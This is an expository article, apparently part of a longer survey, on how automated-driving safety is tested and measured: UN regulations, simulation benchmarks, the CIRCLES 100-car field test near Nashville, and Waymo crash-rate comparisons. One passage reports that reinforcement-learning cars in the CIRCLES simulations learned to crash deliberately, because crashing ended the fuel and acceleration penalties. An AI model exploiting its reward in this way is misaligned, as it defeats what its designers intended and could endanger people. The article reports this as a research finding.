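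Waymo's software thus outperforms an attentive human by much less than it outperforms the people who actually crashed. Waymo's staff built the simulations, the reference driver and the software under test, so the result is not independent. Reconstructed human crashes also leave out any kind of crash that only an automated car would cause. Kusano and colleagues' *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes Waymo's wider programme, which partly addresses this omission by adding conflicts from the company's own driving and scenarios that its experts devise.

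UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a simpler reference driver. Highways News reported that the regulation was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. When another car cuts in, this competent reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

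Suppose a car cuts in while the car behind is closing on it at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the model competent driver brakes, by 5.5 m while braking builds up, and by another 3.9 m before the speeds match, so the model driver needs a gap of about 21 m. If the car cuts in 25 m ahead, the model driver avoids the collision, so an automated system should too. If it cuts in 15 m ahead, the model driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable. An automated car that reacts in half a second could have avoided it, so this standard does not require automated systems to avoid every collision they could.

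### What the new UN rules ask for

The UN's new rules for automated driving cover far more than lane keeping, but rely less on fixed tests. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is the version for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries with different systems, such as the United States.

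Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect after about a month, but the United Nations (2026) did not send the formal notice until 30 July, and it gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version has no direct force in any country. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it into its own rules, but can decline if it gives reasons, according to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026).

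A manufacturer has to test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It also needs an audited process for managing safety, a data recorder in every vehicle, and continuous monitoring once the vehicles are in use. The central document is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, some of them virtual, and choose the scenarios based on claims in the safety case.

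The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules do not specify a single model of that driver. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, with a reference driver as one of several options. In the cut-in example, a reference driver who reacts half a second later needs 26 m instead of 21 m, so a manufacturer that chose the slower driver could excuse every collision between those distances.

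Other parts are also unsettled. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that some requirements have no provision for checking them. Japan wants to consider special rules for systems in which one network does all the driving, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

Monitoring after approval could use near-crashes, which are far more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving 88% of the time, compared with 83% for time to collision, which does not detect tailgating.

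### What benchmark scores measure

Most research groups cannot run a test programme like Waymo's, so they compare their controllers on public benchmarks. NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and HUGSIM are common choices for controllers that use cameras, but they treat collisions differently.

NAVSIM's original score for a four-second plan is

$$\text{score} = C \times R \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2K}{12}$$

*C* is 0 if the plan leads to an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object, and 1 otherwise. *R* is 0 if the car leaves the road. The terms in the fraction score progress (*P*), time to collision (*T*) and comfort (*K*) between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, while one that makes full progress but hits a car scores 0.

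MindDrive was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the driving score for a route by 0.6, as in CARLA's first leaderboard, but the success rate counts only routes without such infractions. A controller that finished every route but hit one car on each would have a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero. Reporting only the driving score can therefore obscure how often the controller collides.

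HUGSIM's score combines progress along the route with collisions, departures from the road, time to collision and comfort. The table gives scores from Rowe and colleagues for three planners at HUGSIM's four difficulty levels. UniAD and the first version of DrivoR learned from human driving.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 64.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 32.7 |
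| DrivoR, cloned | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

The self-play version has the best overall score only because of its lead in medium scenes. The difficulty levels are questionable, since seven of the eight planners that Rowe and colleagues list scored higher in extreme scenes than in hard ones. The extreme scenes can also reward planners for outrunning the attackers, which would be bad driving in ordinary traffic.

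NAVSIM's second version is designed to predict closed-loop results without a full closed-loop simulation. It gives more weight to the shifted positions closest to where the car's first plan would have taken it. Cao and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), found that these scores accounted for about 80% of the variation between planners' closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. But those closed-loop scores also came from a simulator. Results for individual planners can still diverge, as they did for the single-path network that Rowe and colleagues trained by self-play.

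*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) found that most infractions by the planner TransFuser++ on the CARLA leaderboard were collisions. Many of its timeouts and blocked cars also followed a collision. One mistake can therefore lower the score several times, and a list of infractions by type understates the importance of collisions. Of the 1,521 collisions that Koran and colleagues collected as training and test clips, 88% were with vehicles, 9% with fixed objects and 4% with pedestrians.

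Other recorded failures are caused by the benchmark, as most of Gigaflow's Waymax collisions were. HUGSIM reconstructs its images from real recordings, and the images become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path. A planner may therefore fail because of distortions that no real camera would produce. Aggregate scores don't separate these cases from bad driving, so someone has to look at the individual failures.

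The highest-scoring planners are mostly research models that aren't used in any fleet, so they have no crash records to compare with their scores. The tests are also very short. Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 m each and total 33 km. Even if a planner completed them all without a collision, that result would be compatible with an average of one crash every 11 km on similar routes.

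## Road experiments with many automated cars in ordinary traffic

Simulated traffic relies on a model of how people respond to an automated car, and that model may be wrong. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The aim was to smooth stop-and-go waves and save fuel, according to Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*. The consortium did not design the experiment to measure crash avoidance. The automation controlled only the speed, and a trained driver steered each car.

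### From a ring of cars to a motorway

In a stop-and-go wave, one driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and cars further back stop even though nothing blocks the road. Ameli and colleagues describe an early experiment in which 22 cars on a 230 m circular track produced such a wave on their own. In 2016, researchers in Arizona repeated the experiment and controlled one of the cars to damp the wave. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes their setup, which had 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 m around.

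One of their controllers, FollowerStopper, was a hand-written formula that holds a steady speed and slows down only when the gap becomes too short (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). If the car ahead is at least as fast, FollowerStopper commands a stop at gaps below 4.5 m and the desired speed at gaps above 6 m. When the gap is closing at a speed Δv, each threshold grows by Δv²/(2*d*), where *d* is a braking rate. With *d* = 1.5 m/s² and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the stopping threshold rises to 7.5 m. One car with this controller reduced the variance of speeds on the ring by 50–80% and fuel consumption by 20–40%. The track had only one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap in front of it.

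A group at Berkeley then built Flow, open-source software that connects traffic simulators such as SUMO to reinforcement learning programs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the group used Flow to train a network that reproduced the ring-road result in simulation, and later applied the method to motorways and city streets. Before the large test, the researchers tried four cars with learned controllers on Interstate 24.

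### Training behind a recorded driver

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in a single-lane simulator. The first car replayed speeds recorded from a human-driven car on Interstate 24. The learned car followed it, ahead of 24 cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with settings that made traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. Training used proximal policy optimisation on 50-second segments of four recordings and took about six hours on 90 processors. Only one car in the simulation learned, so, unlike in self-play, the policy never drove among copies of itself.

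This policy chose an acceleration, but only a few of the available cars could accept such commands. For the road test, Jang and colleagues trained a version that operated the car's own adaptive cruise control by setting a maximum speed and picking one of three following gaps (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). The final controller used one network below 60 mph and another above it.

The policy received the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current cruise control settings and a target speed from a central server. It also received a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 m, but not how far away it was. The researchers left the distance out so that the controller could run on more types of car. The policy therefore could not keep a safe gap by itself, so the stock cruise control did that using its own radar.

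The server calculated the target speeds from the positions and speeds of the test cars and from a commercial traffic feed. The feed gave average speeds for stretches of about half a mile and was roughly three minutes out of date. The cars did not communicate directly with each other.

The reward for the deployed version was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1a_t^2 - c_2\left(v_t-v_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i - c_4 I_t$$

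where $a_t$ is the acceleration, $v_t$ the speed and $E_t^i$ the fuel that car *i* is using, averaged over the learned car and those behind it. $I_t$ is 1 if the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set the weight of each penalty.

The formula has no term for collisions. The first version of the reward penalised only fuel use and acceleration, so the simulated cars learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. Adding a constant bonus and a penalty for bad gaps did not stop this. The crashes stopped in the third version, when Jang and colleagues counted the fuel used by the whole line of cars, lengthened the training runs and gave the policy the leading car's past speeds. They made these changes together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

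### What kept the cars apart

In the version that commands acceleration, a failsafe overrides the policy and brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap *h* becomes too small:

$$h \le 6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

This is a time-to-collision rule with a six-second limit, but it uses a value higher than the car's actual speed *v* so that it also prevents tailgating. For example, two cars both travelling at 30 m/s must stay more than 30 m apart.

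The rule does not guarantee safety. At 20 m/s it allows a gap of just over 22 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, while the car behind, braking at 3 m/s², needs 67 m. The car behind would need a gap of about 42 m to avoid a crash, even if it reacted instantly. Lichtlé and colleagues added another safety layer for driving on real roads.

In the version used on the road, a program instead kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. Jang and colleagues added the limit based on average speed after drivers complained about the ride. A car standing in a queue therefore always had a speed setting of 20 mph, and the stock cruise control had to keep it from hitting the car ahead.

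*Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) describes other safeguards. The software left the manufacturer's safety systems working. If commands stopped arriving, for example because a program had crashed, the car returned to its normal cruise control. Staff at the headquarters could also switch off the experimental control in any car.

### Five mornings in November

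*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the consortium tested both model-based and AI controllers that week. The learned controller ran on Nissan Rogues, and the Toyota RAV4s ran a different one. The fleet also included Cadillac XT5s. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a hand-designed controller running on just one of the 100 cars dissipated a stop-and-go wave.

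The table shows what the Nissans ran each day, according to Jang and colleagues.

| Day | Main fleet | Smaller trial of the learned controller | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Stock cruise control, more than 80 cars | 5 cars | Delayed commands; speed setting jumped to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars | None listed |
| Wednesday | Learned controller, more than 80 cars | 10 cars | Server offline for about 10 minutes; software mistook some eastbound stretches for westbound |
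| Thursday | Learned controller, more than 80 cars | 10 cars | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | Learned controller, 100 cars | None | None listed |

The figure for Friday is probably rounded up, because the fleet of 100 included two other makes. Far fewer cars were under experimental control at any one moment, and Nice and colleagues counted at most 58 in the traffic towards Nashville. On Friday, the test cars made up about 2.0–2.7% of all traffic, or 2.7–3.6% in the three lanes they used.

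### Smoother traffic, with no control group

The consortium measured the surrounding traffic with I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of the motorway. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes the system as the first in the United States to record the path of every vehicle over several miles. The software often lost track of vehicles, for example at bridges, so the average recorded path covers only 311 m. The cameras cannot measure fuel use, so Jang and colleagues estimated it from the slope of the road and each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration.

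Jang and colleagues compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles further back, because they could not observe the same mornings' traffic without the test cars. Between Wednesday and Friday, speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower close behind the automated cars.

For slower traffic on Friday morning, they also multiplied the variance of speed by the variance of acceleration to get a combined measure of spread. It was 10.23 within 300 m behind an automated car, 29% lower than the 14.40 between 300 and 600 m behind. Multiplying the variances makes the effect look large. If the spreads of speed and acceleration had narrowed equally, each standard deviation would have been only about 8% smaller.

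The automated cars may not have caused all of this difference. Vehicles near them also drove more slowly on average, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the automated cars slowing down to open gaps. A slower vehicle usually burns less fuel per second but takes longer to cover a mile, so the lower fuel consumption behind the automated cars does not show how much fuel the traffic saved per mile. Comparing days doesn't settle this either, because Tuesday, the day with hardly any automated cars, had bad weather. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

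In simulation, the deployed controller raised fuel economy by 9.1% in one congested scenario where 4% of the cars were automated, a higher share than in the road test.

### Cut-ins, takeovers and collisions

Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a large gap to absorb a traffic wave. Lichtlé and colleagues simulated this with a lane-changing model based on data from Interstate 24. With 4% automated cars, lane changes reduced the gain in fuel economy on one recording from 17.1% to 8.4%, although on two of the six recordings the gain was larger with lane changes. These tests provide little evidence about collisions. The policy was trained without lane changes, and the model inserted each new car at a distance that was already safe.

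The test cars stayed in their lanes on the measured stretch, which removed one source of conflict. Jang and colleagues report results for speed and fuel, but no totals for cut-ins, driver takeovers or collisions. Drivers routinely switched off the controller before leaving the motorway, so the number of times they switched it off would not measure emergencies. Ameli and colleagues describe the experiment as "safe and successful".

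Suppose that the whole fleet had no collisions that week. According to Nice and colleagues, it drove 22,752 miles (36,616 km) in 1,022 hours. If cars crash at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a crash is

$$P = e^{-rm}$$

At the Michigan drivers' rate of about three crashes per million miles, the fleet would have had a 93% chance of a week without a crash. Cars that crashed ten times as often would still have had a 51% chance. A week without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than one crash per 7,600 miles, which is 44 times the Michigan rate. The fleet would need 44 such weeks to rule out rates above the Michigan rate, and comparing two crash rates precisely takes many more miles.

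Even this calculation overstates how far the learned controller drove, because Jang and colleagues activated it only in the direction of Nashville and the cars had to drive back after each run. If it drove half the miles, the limit becomes one crash per 3,800 miles. Its share was probably even lower, since most of the cars ran stock cruise control on Monday.

The stock cruise control kept the gap and the driver could brake at any time, so a week without collisions would also not show what had prevented them. The fleet averaged just 22 mph, and the learned controller ran only on a motorway, so it never had to handle crossing traffic.

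Learned controllers can also influence many cars without driving them. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) concerns controllers that set speed limits on a road. Drivers still choose their own following distances, so such a deployment does not test collision avoidance by a learned driving controller.

### A model car among virtual ones

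A small model car can make mistakes that would be unacceptable on a motorway. Jang and colleagues mention a policy that learned to handle a simulated roundabout in Flow, with noise added to its sensor readings, and then drove on a miniature road network without further training.

In *Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving* (2019), Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues continued the training on a real model car, a 1/18-scale DeepRacer, on a three-lane track about 16 m long. The other 12 moving cars and four stationary ones existed only in a simulator. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car, and the simulator checked whether its outline overlapped a virtual one. Training could therefore include collisions without damaging anything. Feng and colleagues later used virtual traffic similarly to test, but not train, a full-size car.

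The policy chose when to change lanes, speed up or slow down, while a separate program steered. Its reward was

$$R = -c_0\,|v-v_{\text{target}}| - \max(p_1,p_2)$$

The first term penalises driving faster or slower than the target speed. The penalty $p_1$ grows as the car gets too close to another car in its own lane, and $p_2$ grows as it gets too close to the nearest car in any lane. The two penalties use separate distances, so the car can leave less room when passing a car in the next lane than when following one.

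The policy first trained entirely in simulation. In one of the runs that Mitchell and colleagues show, it then drove the real car and hit nearly every obstacle, perhaps because the real car responded more slowly than the simulated one. Collisions became rare after the policy trained in mixed reality, although they increased twice during training before falling again.

The trained car also drove more slowly and held up the virtual traffic behind it. The virtual cars followed the IDM and a fixed rule for changing lanes, and they sometimes waited for the learned car to speed up when they could have overtaken. Only one real car was on the track, so the experiment could not show how several learned cars would avoid each other when all of them respond imperfectly.

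## Crash rates of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo. That is about 12,000 times as far as the CIRCLES fleet drove in its week near Nashville. Over such distances, researchers can calculate the rate of real crashes per mile and compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. The comparison needs care because companies and private drivers report crashes under different rules.

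### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, the federal Standing General Order has required companies in the US to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact that caused damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

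Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, often $1,000. Many don't report crashes even when they have to. In 2019, more than half of all US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police.

Differences in which crashes get reported can reverse a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 83% higher, but most of its 372 crashes were bumps that a private driver would not have reported.

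Some crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. To correct for this, researchers can either raise the human crash rate or leave out the automated cars' minor crashes. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes. It assumes that 32% of these crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city.

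Whether a car was towed is a poor measure of how severe a crash was. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated cars were mostly stationary when another vehicle hit them, so heavier damage probably does not explain the difference. Fleet operators also tow cars that a person could still drive but that cannot resume automated driving.

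US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash count includes each of its cars that crashes, so the right comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 instead can nearly double the fleet's apparent risk.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, started with 1,692 reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged reports of the same crash, which left 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these because the automation was not driving, the incident happened off public roads, or it was not a crash, and kept 736 crashes.

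All three then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which ordinary cars do not have. A crash in which an airbag deployed always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the crash usually did not count. When no two of the three agreed, they settled the case by discussion.

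The count includes 80 crashes classed as reportable and 79 classed as possibly reportable. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

The figures for human drivers come from police records and federal mileage estimates for the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They cover about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. The comparison excludes motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

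Waymo's 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles make 1.28 per million. If crashes are rare and independent, a count of *n* has a standard deviation of about √*n*, so a 95% confidence interval for the rate is

$$\frac{64 \pm 1.96\sqrt{64}}{49.96} = \frac{64 \pm 15.7}{49.96} \approx 0.97 \text{ to } 1.59 \text{ per million miles}$$

The human rate of 4.06 is far outside this range. Waymo's rate is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes, because the human count is so large.

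| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to estimate Waymo's rate there with any precision, since they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In San Francisco, the confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 4% to 56% below the human rate. The overall comparison does not change much after adjusting for Waymo having driven more than half its miles in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

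The result depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable, but a moderate error would not overturn it. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if they had classed 203 of the 372 driverless crashes as reportable, or 55% instead of 17%. If they had counted only the 25 they were sure about, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate.

Police involvement is a partial check. The reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers classed as not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, or 1.7 per million miles, which would be 59% below the human rate.

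Teoh and colleagues say the subjective coding may be the main limitation. The companies write the descriptions themselves, often leave out details and sometimes black out the whole text. Jang shows that these descriptions can mislead a reader. He had a language model code them and told it to go by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model coded only seven of them that way.

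The human mileage figures are also uncertain. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal estimate rose by 29% in San Francisco and fell by 18% in Phoenix, perhaps because of an error or a change in reporting. Teoh and colleagues found that these changes did not affect their conclusions. They warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

### Where, when and compared with whom

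Passengers take robotaxis mostly to the denser parts of a city, where human drivers crash more often. To adjust for this, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there (Waymo, 2025). With data up to July 2024, the adjustment raised the human rate of injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

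Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without this weighting, so their human rate may be too low for the streets where Waymo drives. Differences in speed limits may have the opposite effect, because fast roads tend to produce more severe crashes and the human data include many more crashes on such roads. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit is unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones.

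Neither source adjusts for time of day. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. The mileage estimates are annual averages, so researchers cannot compute separate human rates for day and night. None of the cities gets appreciable snow, so the results do not cover winter driving.

The human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet could have a lower rate and still crash in situations that a careful driver would handle. Comparisons with a consistently attentive driver exist only in simulation, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying full attention. In reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's system did better than such a driver, but by a much smaller margin than it did against actual drivers.

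Many human-driven cars are older than Waymo's, but this explains little of the difference in insurance claims. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering about 25 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than all insured drivers and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models. For injury claims, the figures were 92% and 90%.

### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo car.

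Empty cars lower a driverless fleet's injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with occupied ones, Waymo's rate would have been about 0.39, or 74% lower than the human rate. This adjustment is rough because it is based on only 64 crashes.

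Jang found that counting only occupied cars had a larger effect on the share of crashes that injure someone. Among driverless cars from all companies, 28% of the more severe crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, which closes 42% of the gap. But occupied cars also drive different routes at different times from empty ones, so occupancy may not be the only cause.

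Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Driving without occupants does prevent some injuries, but this benefit shrinks if empty robotaxis add to the traffic.

### Waymo's own figures

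*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

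Waymo has kept updating the figures with the same methods. By June 2026, they covered nearly five times as many miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

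These reductions have been stable. After 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag deployments and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo's employees chose the methods, but other researchers can check the results because the company publishes its mileage by location and the federal report number of each crash. The correction for unreported crashes and the weighting by location both favour Waymo. Without them, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.0 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 66% lower.

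The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
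| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Those with an airbag deployment fell by 41%. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, and 19 secondary crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 30. Both differences could be due to chance.

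Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The airbag figures fit this pattern, since a rear-end collision usually sets off front airbags in the car behind, not in the car it hits.

An automated car that brakes abruptly, as simulated cars did in Scheel and colleagues' experiments, could cause other drivers to hit it from behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers would probably hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the confidence interval ranges from 65% less to 3% more. Unexpected braking may still cause some of these crashes, but the overall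 rate shows no sign of a large problem.

The Institute's figures are less favourable for cyclists. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the 2.5 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is well below the human rate or several times higher. Waymo's count is nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, and it is much stronger evidence because it covers five times the distance.

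### Two answers for San Francisco

In San Francisco, the Institute found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The Institute also calculated an injury rate, which helps explain the gap between the two figures.

| San Francisco, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
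| IIHS, injury crashes, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Most of the gap disappears when both sources count injuries. In the Institute's data, crashes without a recorded injury were slightly more frequent for Waymo (1.25 per million miles) than for human drivers (1.13). But the human figure looks too low, because human drivers in Phoenix had about the same rate of injury crashes as those in San Francisco but almost three times as many crashes without a recorded injury.

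Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 instead of California's $1,000, may explain part of this. Waymo also points out that California's police data systematically omit crashes that only damage property, which is why it stopped showing police-reported rates on its main page. But human drivers in Los Angeles, also in California, had twice San Francisco's rate of crashes without a recorded injury, so state rules cannot explain all of it.

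The remaining gap, between 76% and 90%, comes mainly from the human crash rate. Waymo's figure of 6.71 is more than five times the Institute's 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, leaving a factor of about 3.6, much of which probably reflects location. The Institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo starts from county records and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most.

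Waymo also counts more injuries against its own cars than the Institute does, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.31. It includes every alleged injury, even in crashes that the Institute's researchers left out as too minor to report. Waymo's 0.67 is still 47% lower than the Institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.27, a comparison that uses the figure least favourable to Waymo from each source. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is therefore clearly lower than the human rate, but how much lower depends heavily on which human drivers and crashes the comparison includes.

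### Deaths

Companies reported no fatal crash under the Standing General Order for cars at this level of automation between July 2021 and December 2024. The formula used for the Tennessee fleet applies here too. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%, a record of zero in *N* miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles in those years, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate almost three times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had a 33% chance of covering the same 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

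A fleet needs to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a lower national rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, and showing that a fleet is below that rate would take 224 million miles without a fatal crash. The 2.2 rate is the better comparison for Waymo because it covers vehicles in the cities where Waymo operates and excludes motorways.

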